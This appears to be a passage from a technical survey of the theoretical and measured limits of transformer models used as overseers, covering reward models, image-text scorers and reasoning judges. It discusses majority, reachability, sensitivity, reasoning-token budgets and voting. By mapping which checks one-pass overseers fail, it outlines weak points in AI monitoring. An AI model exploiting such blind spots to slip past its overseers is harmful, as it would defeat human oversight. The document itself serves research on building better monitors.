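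Two tests used more natural material. One gave the models hotel reviews and asked them either to find the single negative review or to decide whether most were positive. The other showed them a short Python program made of assignments such as x0 = x6 and asked whether a given variable ended up with the value "a". The models were much better at finding the negative review than at judging whether most reviews were positive or tracing the variable, which involve the majority and reachability problems respectively.

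The majorities in the tests were as narrow as possible or nearly so. A list of size 200 contained 101 of one digit and 100 of the other, and at size 100 the hotel reviews split 53 to 50. An overseer that fails on these might still recognise a majority of 150 to 50.

GPT-5.2, a later model, showed the same pattern. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) tested it on 500 examples of each of the three main hard problems at each of six sizes from 5 to 101. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy quickly fell to chance as the problems grew. It was still almost perfect at equality and at finding the largest number in a list.

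### A hypothesis about trained models

Schnabel and colleagues hypothesise that trained transformers have what they call limited "effective bandwidth", though no one has proved that a transformer's bandwidth must be small and fixed. They say they don't know the cause of this limit, and suggest that it might even help a model generalise in ordinary language.

A transformer can compute majority, so the hypothesis does not describe a limit of the architecture. The count of ones in a list of 201 digits fits in 8 bits, and a single 16-bit number inside a transformer can hold that. One attention head that spreads its weight evenly over the list computes the share of ones directly, and majority is well inside TC0. The architecture can also handle the Python test. Each variable copies one that the program has already set, so the doubling method for single citations can follow a chain of 200 assignments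 in eight rounds, and a model with dozens of layers has room for that. The failures on these two tasks therefore more likely mean that training did not produce suitable weights than that none exist.

The model also overstates what transformers can do in some ways. Its functions have perfect information about positions and unlimited computing power. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that some BAPOs solve problems that no computer can solve, such as deciding whether a given program halts on every input. A problem that is easy for a BAPO may therefore be impossible for a transformer.

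### Repeating the text

Under these permissive assumptions, repeating the text makes every problem easy, requiring only one bit and no attended tokens. Suppose the input is a text, a divider and the same text again. Wherever the input is cut, at least one side contains a complete copy. If the divider is in the prefix, the first function has a complete copy and can send the answer as a single bit. Otherwise, the third function has a complete copy and can compute the answer itself.

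Tomlinson and colleagues regard this as a defect and fix it by requiring that a machine with the same limits be able to compute the summary of the prefix, at every cut of that prefix. This makes sense for a decoder, which builds its internal state for a prefix by the same process that later produces the answer. The first function can then no longer solve a hard problem outside those limits, and the problems described above as easy or hard remain so.

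Repetition does help real models, because every position in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated the whole prompt for seven models that answered without reasoning. Accuracy improved significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and got significantly worse in none. The gains on multiple-choice questions were larger when the options came before the question, as expected if the difficulty is that the model reads the options before it knows the question. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help.

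The largest gain they quote is on finding the 25th name in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21% to 97%. The names were not numbered, so the model had to count them, although in theory the task is a lookup, which is easy without repetition. In the lookup test of Schnabel and colleagues, every item had its number beside it.

Leviathan and colleagues did not test reachability, majority or triple matching, so their results don't show whether repetition helps with those. Repetition can't remove the circuit bound, because a second copy adds no layers. The added memory and computation also become a problem for long documents. According to *PARTREP* (2026), repeating the full prompt doubles the memory for stored keys and values and quadruples the computation for attention while the model reads the prompt. *PARTREP* repeats only the tokens that are hardest to predict from their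 context, which keeps most of the benefit with 59% of the memory and 79% of the computation that full repetition requires.

### Scorers that compare two vectors

Some overseers compress the output much more. CLIP, a widely used image-text scorer, has one network that turns an image into a vector of length 1 and another that does the same for a caption. The score is the inner product of the two vectors, which is highest when they point the same way. A standard reward model also computes its score from one vector, but it processes the prompt and response together first. In CLIP, neither network has access to the other's input, so an image gets the same vector whatever the caption is. This makes scoring fast, because a developer can compute each vector once and compare it with millions of others.

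Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, list four things that such a space of vectors should represent: which objects are present, which attribute belongs to which object, where the objects are, and negation. They argue that a space that correctly represents which objects are present cannot represent any of the other three. In the abstract they make the stronger claim that no two of the four are compatible, but their proofs cover only the pairs that include the first.

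For attributes, they derive that the best vector for an image of two objects is the sum of the vectors for the separate objects, rescaled to length 1. The vector for a red car is mostly the vector for a car, plus a small multiple of the vector for "red". Apart from the rescaling, this gives

red car and black ball = (1 − δ)(car + ball) + p · red + q · black = black car and red ball

where δ, p and q are small numbers. The sum doesn't record which colour goes with which object, so both images get the same score for every caption.

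For negation, they derive that the vector for "not a cat" must be the exact opposite of the vector for "a cat". But "not a cat" and "not a dog" should be more similar than "a cat" and "a dog" are, because both negations are true of almost everything. Reversing both vectors leaves their inner product unchanged, so the two pairs are equally similar. They use a related argument to show that the space cannot represent both an object's location and its position relative to another object.

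These derivations assume more than the conditions require. The first condition only requires captions naming the right objects to score higher than captions naming the wrong ones. Kang and colleagues replace it with an optimum at which the vector for two objects is exactly the sum of the vectors for each. An encoder could give the two images with swapped colours slightly different vectors and still satisfy the first condition. For any finite set of images and captions, vectors with enough coordinates can give every matching pair a higher score than every mismatched one. The argument is therefore better evidence that adding up concepts loses information than that no CLIP-like scorer could work.

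The measured results are nevertheless poor. In these three tests, guessing gives 25%:

| Scorer | Attributes (CLEVR-bind) | Positions (WhatsUp) | Negation (NegBench, COCO images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 20.2 | 30.5 | 41.5 |
| SigLIP | 13.3 | 26.0 | 26.3 |
| BLIP | 11.1 | 24.4 | 20.5 |
| Dense map on CLIP ViT-B/16 | 39.9 | 63.7 | 48.6 |

A version of CLIP fine-tuned on similar wrong captions scored 72.4% on another test of attributes, where guessing would score 50%. Its vectors must therefore separate at least some images or captions that differ only in which object has which attribute.

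The dense map, the repair that Kang and colleagues propose, keeps CLIP's two networks unchanged but compares every word of the caption with every patch of the image. A small network trained on about 20,000 examples then turns the grid of comparisons into a score. The large gain on positions suggests that CLIP's networks had computed useful information that the single vectors lost, though some of the gain may come from the extra training. On more natural captions in which two objects had swapped places, the dense map scored 59.8% and ordinary CLIP 60.2%. The dense map reached 63.8% when a language model helped simplify the captions and identify words for spatial relations.

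An earlier proof, in *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* (Brody, 2023), uses an even stricter standard, under which every true caption must score exactly 1 and every caption whose negation is true must score exactly −1. A score of 1 means that the caption and the picture have identical vectors. "A cat or a dog" is true of a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog, so both pictures must have the same vector. "A cat" must then score 1 for both, although it should score −1 for the dog. A practical scorer only has to rank true captions above false ones, so this contradiction is weak evidence of how often it will fail.

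Changing how the scorer uses the vectors can also help. *SpaceVLM* (2025) reports that images of the same thing form compact clusters in CLIP's space, and represents a negated description as a region instead of a single point. Other vision-language models process the image and caption together, so the argument about separate vectors doesn't apply to them, though the decoders among them still have to get everything relevant to the last token. Kang and colleagues did not compare models that process both together, and no equivalent test of image judges from 2026 appears to be public.

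## Properties a transformer could represent but training does not find

Transformers lack the perceptron's guarantee that training finds suitable weights whenever they exist. They are trained by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the error on a batch of examples. This reaches good weights only if a series of small improvements leads to them, and for some properties no such series exists. Developers can do more about this kind of failure than about a limit of the architecture, because they can change the examples, the labels or the way the model computes its score.

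### Sensitive properties

The average sensitivity of a property is the number of bits in an input that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings of length n. For parity, every flip changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is n. For majority with odd n, a flip can change the answer only when the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by one. With three bits, 000 and 111 have no such flip and each of the other six strings has two, so the average is 12/8 = 1.5. In general it is n · C(n−1, (n−1)/2) / 2ⁿ⁻¹, where C counts the ways to choose half of n−1 bits. This grows like the square root of n, from about 8 at 101 bits to about 80 at 10,001 bits, compared with 101 and 10,001 for parity.

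Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain why high sensitivity makes a property hard to learn. An attention head that spreads its weight over n tokens takes an average, so flipping one bit changes the result by only about 1/n, yet for parity that flip must reverse the verdict. Layer normalisation can magnify such a small change. It divides each vector by its own spread, so if the numbers in a vector are nearly equal, tiny differences among them become large. Researchers had already built a transformer by hand that computes parity this way. Hahn and Rofin proved that if the weights stay bounded, the magnification needed for parity must keep growing with the length of the input. Majority does not need this growth on average.

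Heavy magnification makes the weights fragile. A slight random change to them disturbs the nearly equal numbers, the magnification drops, and single bits stop mattering. The theorem concerns a transformer that is much wider than it is deep. Suppose its outputs are always +1 or −1, change all its weights by a small random amount, and measure the expected squared change in its output. For long enough inputs, and however small the change to the weights, this is at least about

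average sensitivity / n

apart from a correction that shrinks exponentially with the width. For parity the ratio is 1, which is also the squared error of a model that answers 0 every time. For majority it tends to zero, so the theorem sets no limit. Any weights that compute parity are therefore surrounded by weights that are nearly useless on long inputs, and gradient descent has little to guide it towards the right spot. A model that lands slightly to one side of it may do well at the lengths it trained on and fail at longer ones.

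Hahn and Rofin trained small transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much random changes to the weights altered the output. The effect grew steadily with input length for parity, but for majority it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. Some runs did learn parity on 25 bits, so training can find it at a short, fixed length. In those runs, the effect rose sharply just as the error fell to zero.

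The theorem covers transformers in which every position attends to the whole text, which excludes decoders, and it describes the region around a solution rather than the path that training takes. It also averages over random strings, while proofs and reports are not random. For example, in a sound proof of ten steps, spoiling any one step changes whether the property "every step of this proof is valid" holds. But nearly every random pattern of valid and invalid steps has several invalid ones, so changing one step rarely changes the answer, and the average sensitivity is only 10/2⁹, or about 0.02. The property is extremely easy by this measure, but a developer can learn little from that about how an overseer will handle proofs that are almost entirely right.

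### Properties that give no partial clue

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a measure that depends on the distribution of inputs. The globality degree of a task is the smallest number of input positions that, together with a count of how often each token occurs in the whole input, give usable information about the answer. Information is usable if it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n as the input length n grows. Minsky and Papert's order also counts input points, but it requires a perfect decision from many partial tests combined, while globality requires only that one small set of positions give usable information.

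The main example is the cycle task. The input lists the links of a graph whose 2n points form either one ring or two separate rings of n. It also names two points, which lie opposite each other on the single ring or on different rings, and the model must decide whether a path connects them. With n = 3, the graph is either a hexagon or two triangles. Both have 15 pairs of links, of which 6 share a point and 9 don't, so two links aren't enough to tell the graphs apart. In general, any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, and the globality degree is at least n.

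Early in training, a model needs a crude rule that beats guessing, which it can then improve. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently find such a rule exactly when the globality degree stays constant as inputs grow. They proved only part of the negative direction, that a transformer cannot do this when the degree grows. Their proof covers a variant of the task with either one ring of 3n points or three rings of n points, in a fixed layout, and assumes an idealised form of gradient descent that averages over all possible inputs. Relabelling the points gives a huge family of tasks that look alike to an untrained model but have nearly unrelated answers, so the gradient barely depends on which task the model is trained on.

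The evidence for the original cycle task comes from experiments. Abbe and colleagues trained models with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters, and the number of training steps they needed rose roughly exponentially with n. The smallest model had not learned rings of seven after 100,000 steps. When easier examples were mixed in, so that ring sizes ranged from two to seven, a model learned the smaller sizes first and began to get size seven right within 30,000 steps. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, because easy examples lower the globality degree of the mixture.

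### Training graphs that suit the model's depth

Ordinary random graphs contain clues about whether one point connects to another, and a model can use them without following any path. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on random graphs with 24 points and 24 one-way links, and it reached about 80% accuracy. On graphs made of rings, where every point has the same number of links, it answered "connected" every time, even when the path was only two links long. A simple rule that answers "not connected" if no link leaves the first point or none arrives at the second, and "connected" otherwise, gets about 82% on the random graphs. In almost every case where the model answered "not connected", one of these conditions held.

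In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) worked out when training produces such a shortcut and when it produces a method that follows paths. Their models receive a graph as a table of links and must predict whether a path joins each pair of points. A two-layer transformer trained on random 20-point graphs was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, or two separate clusters, each with all its points linked to one another, it got almost none completely right. More layers and a long search over training settings didn't help.

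The model was deep enough for the chains. Suppose each point starts a layer with a list of the points within distance r. Attention can give two points a positive score if their lists overlap, which means they are at most 2r apart. Each point then adds the lists of the points it attends to, extending its reach to 3r. Starting from distance 1, L layers therefore cover distance 3ᴸ. Points on a ten-point chain are at most nine links apart, so two layers are enough. For a simplified transformer with no negative weights, Ye and colleagues proved that 3ᴸ is also the largest distance it can handle on every graph.

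They also showed that, under certain symmetry assumptions, the weights of this simplified model split into two parts. One follows paths of links, and the other is a shortcut that ignores the layout and treats two points as connected if both have many links. When two connected points in a training graph are farther apart than the model can reach, the path-following part can't identify them as connected, so training strengthens the shortcut instead. Training on disconnected graphs weakens the shortcut, because it gives false connections on them. Which part dominates depends on how many of the training graphs have connected points beyond the model's reach.

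Ye and colleagues then removed from the training data every graph with connected points more than nine links apart. The same standard two-layer transformer then generalised to the two chains and did better on the clusters too. Training graphs can also be too easy. A one-layer model, which can reach distance 3, did best overall when the training graphs went up to that distance. It could not handle longer chains when the training graphs stopped at distance 2, and allowing distance 4 brought back the shortcut. A small share of overlong graphs did no harm.

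If overseers learn in the same way, adding longer and harder proofs to a one-pass judge's training set could make it worse at following arguments, because training on proofs it cannot check would reward it for predicting the labels from length or style. Nobody appears to have tried the equivalent experiment on a reward model.

### Seven theories and 19 tasks

In October 2026 Altabaa and colleagues compared the theories by using each to predict whether tasks would be "easy" or "hard", for as many of 19 tasks as it covered. They ran three experiments. In the first, they trained a four-layer transformer on each task, using up to 65,536 examples and input sizes from 8 to 256. In the second, they trained models of three sizes, with nine ways of encoding position, on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on inputs of size up to 256. In the third, they gave five pretrained language models (GPT-5,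 GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) three worked examples and had them answer with reasoning switched off. They counted a task as easy if the best run or model covered at least 90% of the distance from chance to perfect accuracy at the largest size.

The numbers below show how many predictions matched the outcome. The last row is a rule that calls every task hard.

| Theory | What limits the machine | New inputs, same size (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Language models (17 tasks) |
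|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | attention picks one earlier position; no counting in cycles | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | fixed depth, no majority gates | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | fixed depth, with majority gates | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | information moves only as counts of earlier positions | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | many small machines exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | a short summary and a few attended tokens | 12 | 8 | 8 |
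| Sensitivity | average sensitivity must grow more slowly than n | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| "Always hard" | – | 11 | 10 | 15 |

TC0 did badly on language models because it is an upper bound. "Easy" means only that the theorem doesn't rule the task out, and TC0 rules out very little. C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs can be translated directly into transformers, did best of the seven in every column. It scored 12 out of 17 on language models, but the models failed 15 of those tasks, so calling every task hard would have scored higher. C-RASP did beat that rule in the two experiments with small transformers.

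The small transformers learned majority and computed it correctly on inputs eight times longer than any in training. They learned neither parity nor reachability, even at size 8. They did learn to find the previous occurrence of a symbol and report what came after it, although C-RASP predicts that this is hard because it has no way to look something up by its content. Two such lookups in a row worked only at size 8, and three never worked, although a transformer can represent any fixed number of them.

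The language models were robust only at detecting or finding a single item, such as a 0 in a row of ones or a particular link in a list. They failed at majority on long lists and at reading off the symbol at a given position. A four-layer transformer had learned both tasks from scratch, so the failures must come from what the language models learned or how they split text into tokens, not from the architecture. The newest of the five models, GPT-5.4 mini, dates from March 2026, so today's models may do better.

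The results were reversed for finding a particular link in a list, where the small transformers failed and the language models succeeded. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the list and, during training, labelled every link as the right one or not. With these changes, the small model learned the task at every size but one. The amount of feedback may also explain why the reachability results differ from those of Ye and colleagues, whose models received a ready-made table and a label for each of the 400 entries in a 20-point graph. Altabaa and colleagues gave their models a list of links and one yes-or-no answer per question. This is an argument for labelling individual steps when training an overseer, even if developers only want a verdict on the whole.

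### Right about parity for the wrong reason

Star-free, AC0 and C-RASP all predict that transformers fail at parity because no suitable weights exist, and the small transformers did fail. But there are only 256 possible eight-bit inputs, and a four-layer transformer can easily store the answer to each. The largest training set contained 65,536 examples, so each input appeared about 256 times in every pass through the data. Even so, accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1% in the five runs, little better than guessing. The limit in these theories concerns long inputs and can't explain this result, so the failure came from training.

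Altabaa and colleagues suspect that sensitivity is closest to the real mechanism. It fits the pattern, but the theorem concerns very long inputs and can't explain a failure at eight bits. Hahn and Rofin also got some of their models to learn parity on 25 bits, with a different kind of transformer and different training settings. Globality, by contrast, predicts that parity is learnable, because the number of ones determines parity and globality assumes the model already has that count. Abbe and colleagues therefore expect that some standard transformer can learn it with the right setup. They expect difficulty only when the model must find the parity of a large hidden subset of the bits. No current theory explains all of these results.

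### Two ways to read a score from one language model

The way a developer turns a language model into an overseer also affects what training finds. Razin and colleagues compared two kinds of reward model built from the same language model, with the same data and the same training objective. An explicit reward model computes its score from the internal vector for the whole response, as in the standard formula. An implicit reward model uses the probability that the language model assigns to the response:

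r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x, π_ref is that probability before training, and β is a fixed positive number. The score is high if training has made the response more likely.

An implicit model can learn to recognise correct responses without learning to write them. One suggested reason why implicit models usually rank responses less accurately than explicit ones was that they must learn to do both, since raising a response's score also makes the model more likely to produce it. Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. These are generally hard to find but easy to check. They trained both kinds of model from Pythia-1B to prefer correct routes to incorrect ones. On new graphs, the explicit model ranked 98.0% of the pairs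 correctly and the implicit model 99.3%, but the implicit model produced no correct routes when asked to write them. They also proved that an implicit model can prefer correct responses by a margin δ while making them at most exp(δ/β) times as likely as before, so correct responses that start out very unlikely can remain very unlikely.

The test doesn't show that either model can follow long chains. Every response listed each point exactly once, so a checker only had to look up whether each consecutive pair was linked in the graph. Each lookup is separate from the others, even though a Hamiltonian cycle sounds like a global property.

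Razin and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to the implicit model's greater dependence on wording. In a simplified analysis where the internal vectors stay fixed, a training step on one response changes the explicit model's score for another according to how similar their vectors are, and these vectors largely reflect meaning. The change in the implicit model's score also depends on which tokens the two responses share. Making one word more likely at a given position makes its alternatives less likely there, so the score of a good response can rise while the score of its paraphrase falls.

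This happened in a deliberately simple experiment, where explicit and implicit models learned to prefer a few fixed ways of agreeing with a statement to a few fixed ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of model ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

With realistic data the differences were smaller and did not all favour the same side. These are average accuracies for six language models of one to eight billion parameters, after training on general chat or on mathematics:

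| Training data | Test responses | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on mathematics, the explicit and implicit models were equally accurate on held-out problems from the same dataset, so a developer who tested only on those would have had no reason to prefer either. On mathematics from another benchmark, the explicit models remained almost perfect, while the implicit models did little better than guessing. But after training on chat, the implicit models were ten points better on mathematics and code, a result that Razin and colleagues don't explain.

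## Overseers that reason before they judge, and how many tokens they need

An overseer with 40 layers that judges a text in one pass applies 40 rounds of attention before giving its verdict. If it writes out its reasoning first, each new token goes back in at the first layer and passes through all 40 rounds. After 2,000 tokens, the verdict can depend on a sequence of up to 80,000 rounds, each building on the one before.

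Without written tokens, information only moves up through the layers. The second layer at a later position can use what the first layer computed at earlier positions, but not what the fortieth layer computed there. Only a written token can carry information from the top layer back to the bottom, and with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each one carries at most 17 bits. That is enough to record the overseer's place in a long argument. To trace citations, the overseer can write the number of the line it has reached, look up which line that one cites, and write that number next. Minsky and Papert's two-pointer algorithm is serial in the same way. Filler tokens let a model do more computation, but not more serial steps, because the model does not choose them and they carry no results.

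### What each budget allows

The gain depends on how the number of reasoning tokens grows with the length n of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out much of the following ladder, which Tomlinson and colleagues summarise together with related results:

| Reasoning tokens | What a transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | still only problems in TC0 |
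| Proportional to n | anything a Turing machine can decide in that many steps, but probably not every context-free language |
| Polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | every problem that some algorithm can decide |

Logarithmically many reasoning tokens add no computational power, because a circuit of fixed depth can test every possible chain of reasoning in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. If a model reads a million tokens and writes 20 tokens of reasoning, each a 0 or a 1, there are about a million possible chains. With a larger vocabulary, the number of chains is a higher power of the input length, but still polynomial.

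Context-free languages have nested grammars, like those of most programming languages. The "probably" in the table rests on a conjecture about how fast a computer can parse them. Polynomially many tokens cannot take a model beyond P, because an ordinary computer can reproduce each token in polynomial time. But P includes every check that the circuit bound put in doubt, including whether a conclusion follows when there are many alternative derivations. NP-complete questions, such as whether any timetable satisfies a list of constraints, would need more than polynomially many tokens unless P = NP.

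Reasoning also makes up for low bandwidth. Schnabel and colleagues proved that a BAPO, their model of how much information can cross any point in a text, can solve every decidable problem with a 2-bit summary and three attended tokens if it may reason without limit. The BAPO simulates a Turing machine by writing out the whole tape after every step. Each new copy differs from the last only near where the Turing machine is working, so the next symbol depends on just a few symbols of the previous copy. Each maximum input length requires a different BAPO, but the bandwidth stays the same. Copying the tape takes many tokens, about a billion for a computation of a million steps on a tape of 1,000 cells.

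### Why the reasoning must grow with the text

Tomlinson and colleagues proved that a BAPO with any fixed bandwidth needs a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the size of the input to solve majority, triple matching or reachability. For reachability, the size is the number of links.

The proof extends the one for machines that answer without reasoning first. It constructs two texts that have different right answers but the same summary, ending and attended tokens, so the machine writes the same first token of reasoning for both. That token is added to both endings, so they still match. If the tokens that the machine attends to at each later step also match, it writes the same reasoning and gives the same verdict for both texts, and the verdict is wrong for one of them.

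The proof needs more shared text for each reasoning token to keep the attended tokens identical. Take a machine with a 2-bit summary and one attended token that must judge whether most reviews are positive. There are four possible summaries and five possible endings, and for each of the 20 combinations, a reasoning token uses up at most one shared positive review and one shared negative review. The proof therefore needs 40 shared reviews per reasoning token, plus ten more reviews in total to make the texts differ. A machine that writes 100 tokens must misjudge some list of 4,010 reviews, and doubling the tokens to 200 raises the length of that list to 8,010.

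Tomlinson and colleagues also found methods that come close to these limits. They used the stricter version of the model because, in the original version, a machine could solve any problem in n + 1 tokens by copying out the text.

- **Majority:** The machine writes the running count in binary after each item. With 1,000 reviews this takes about ten tokens per review, or 10,000 in total. A language model can usually write the count as a single token, which brings the total down to about 1,000.
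- **Triple matching:** Suppose the last entry is 3 and the machine is considering an earlier entry of 5. It writes −8, the number that would cancel both, and then records whether −8 is in the list. Two tokens per entry are enough, so the method matches the lower bound up to a constant.
- **Reachability:** The machine visits one point at a time and rewrites the list of points still to visit, which takes up to about n² tokens for n points. This matches the lower bound when most pairs of points have a link between them. For sparser graphs there is a gap, and nobody knows whether a number of tokens proportional to points plus links would do.

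Some problems that are hard to solve in one pass need relatively few reasoning tokens. In pointer chasing, each entry points to exactly one other entry, and the task is to follow the pointers for a given number of steps. The overseer writes one token per step, however long the text is. If each line of a proof cites one earlier line, tracing a conclusion back through 30 citations takes 30 tokens, whether the proof has 1,000 lines or a million. The search takes many more tokens when lines cite several others, because the overseer may have to try several citations before finding the right one.

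### A code change with 20,000 dependency links

Suppose an overseer must decide whether a change to one function can affect a company's payment code. The program has 5,000 functions and 20,000 dependencies between them. The developer allows the overseer 2,000 tokens of reasoning, or one token for every ten dependencies.

The linear lower bound does not show that this is too few, because it omits a constant factor. The search method for reachability uses no summary and three attended tokens. For a machine with that bandwidth, the proof guarantees an error only if the number of reasoning tokens is below the number of links divided by 96, which here means at most 208 tokens. The search method could take 25 million tokens, and the theory does not settle whether any number between the two is enough.

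On graphs with 101 points and 303 links, GPT-5.2 was almost always right when Tomlinson and colleagues told it to reason in exactly 200 words, but not when they told it to reason in exactly 100. If the number of words needed grows in proportion to the number of links, a graph with 20,000 links would take roughly 6,600 to 13,200 words, which is too many for a budget of 2,000 tokens because that holds fewer than 2,000 words.

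The overseer might still find a path early and correctly report that the change affects the payment code. To show that it doesn't, the overseer has to follow every link leading from the changed function, so running out of tokens without finding a path is weak evidence that the change is harmless. The budget could be enough if few functions depend on the changed one. An overseer that can run code can also do the search with fewer tokens by writing a short program to follow the links, an option the BAPO model leaves out.

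### How far the lower bounds apply to transformers

The lower bounds apply to the worst input of each length and assume that transformers have fixed bandwidth, which nobody has proved. Transformers can compute majority in one pass, so the linear bound for majority is a hypothesis about how trained large language models behave, not a limit on the architecture.

The results for transformers themselves are either weaker or cover only special kinds of transformer. Logarithmically many tokens are too few for reachability if TC0 differs from NL. Tomlinson and colleagues also cite proofs by Bavandpour and colleagues that transformers in which each attention head selects exactly one position need a number of tokens proportional to n for parity. For reachability in graphs without cycles, these transformers need a number of tokens that grows slightly faster than the number of links.

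### Tests with reasoning switched on

With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was almost perfect at majority, triple matching and reachability for all sizes up to 101, even at its lowest reasoning setting. The number of reasoning tokens it used on these tasks grew roughly linearly with size, but tended to level off when it had to find the largest number in a list or compare two lists, which are both easy for a BAPO. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on majority and triple matching at size 101, more than 80 per entry, and its accuracy on majority still fell to about 75%.

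A model may write more than it needs to, so these counts alone don't show how few tokens would be enough. Tests with word limits are more informative. Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and asked for visible reasoning of 50, 100 or 200 words. At 50 and 100 words, accuracy on triple matching and reachability fell as the inputs grew. At 200 words, the model had enough room even for inputs of size 101, which suggests that its hidden reasoning was longer than necessary.

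GPT-5.2 did poorly on Majority in these tests for a different reason. Counting one digit at a time needs little bandwidth, but the model often jumped straight to a wrong total or refused to count step by step, even when the prompt told it to count that way. Tomlinson and colleagues presume that OpenAI had trained or instructed it not to reveal its reasoning.

Schnabel and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in other models. OpenAI's o3, with no limit on its reasoning, did extremely well on the three hard problems at sizes up to 200, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did nearly as well. Both often wrote thousands of tokens, sometimes more than 10,000. Models without built-in reasoning, which had to stay under 250 words, improved only modestly and mostly on small inputs.

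With medium reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of Altabaa and colleagues' tasks at sizes up to 128, including parity and reachability, which it could not solve at size 128 without reasoning. The exceptions were binary addition, bracket matching and a task that combined three lookups. The bracket failures probably came from an awkward answer format, which required listing every legal next symbol after each position.

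Much less is known about how a judge's accuracy changes with the length of its reasoning. Subramanian's test on JudgeBench compared only two budgets, no reasoning and about 4,000 tokens. Nobody appears to have published a full curve of accuracy against reasoning length for judges from 2026. Tomlinson and colleagues report that research on reasoning in general gives mixed results. *When More Is Less* (Wu et al., 2026) argues that accuracy rises with length up to a point, then falls as errors accumulate. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng et al., 2026) found that longer reasoning was correlated with lower accuracy in mathematics and science. Models may write more on difficult problems, so this correlation does not show that a shorter chain would have given a better answer.

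### One long chain or many short ones

Developers can also divide a reasoning budget among several short judgments and take a vote. This is faster than one long chain because the judgments can run at the same time, and it uses less compute per token because the computation for attention grows with the square of a chain's length. But *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) shows that for some problems no practical number of votes can replace one long chain.

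The task is a form of reachability. A graph has two identical, disconnected parts, and the model must decide which of two target points is in the same part as the starting point. If TC0 differs from L, a single chain of polynomial length can solve this, but a majority vote among polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than guessing. A chain of constant length adds a fixed number of passes, so a circuit of fixed depth can reproduce it. The vote adds one majority gate, so the whole computation is still in TC0.

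Mirtaheri and colleagues study chains of intermediate length with a simplified model in which each reasoning step reveals the neighbours of one point. Suppose the two parts are separate paths of 20 links each, with shuffled labels. A run of 19 steps always finds the answer, but one of nine or fewer is right exactly half the time because it cannot connect the two ends of the path.

Their second example shows that voting can fail even when each chain is long enough to write down the shortest path. The path passes through d junctions, and each junction offers a short route of l links and a long one of 2l to the next. The routes can't be distinguished in advance, so a run takes 1.5 × l steps per junction on average. A run with a budget clearly below 1.5 × l × d steps can finish only if it happens to take the short route unusually often. The chance of this shrinks exponentially with d, so the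 number of votes needed grows exponentially. A run with a budget somewhat above 2 × l × d steps almost always succeeds.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers on graphs of this kind with added dead ends. At depth five, a model that had learned to write out a full search always found a valid path, while one trained to write only the shortest path never did. The second model was in effect guessing at each junction, which succeeds with probability 1/(3 × 4^(d−1)), or once in 768 attempts at depth five. At these success rates, a checker that accepts any chain containing a valid path, and picks a target at random if there is none, would need about 1,770 short chains to reach 95% accuracy at depth five and about 1.8 million at depth ten.

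Three open language models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on a smaller graph. They needed roughly 1,000 tokens of reasoning to do better than chance, partly because they began by describing their general approach. Voting helped only after that many tokens. Once the chains of reasoning were long enough, adding votes improved accuracy with less compute than lengthening the chains did.

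The simplified model is a heuristic, since nobody has proved that transformers reason one neighbour at a time. But the argument about constant-length chains applies directly to a panel of one-pass judges. Voting removes much of the noise if the judges' errors are independent and each judge is right more often than not, but it doesn't help if every judge has to guess because it cannot follow the argument.

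Training can lengthen a model's reasoning even if nobody instructs the model to reason longer. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a model that had learned to write short paths and repeatedly fine-tuned it on its own answers that contained a valid path. At depth three, the share of its answers with a valid path rose from 21% to 92% after four rounds, and its chains of thought grew longer. The same method might teach an overseer to reason for long enough, if something can check its answers during training.

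### Models that loop without writing

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, so it gains serial depth without generating intermediate tokens. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* constructs one that solves graph connectivity by repeating a two-layer block. For some checks, a few loops could in principle replace a long written search.

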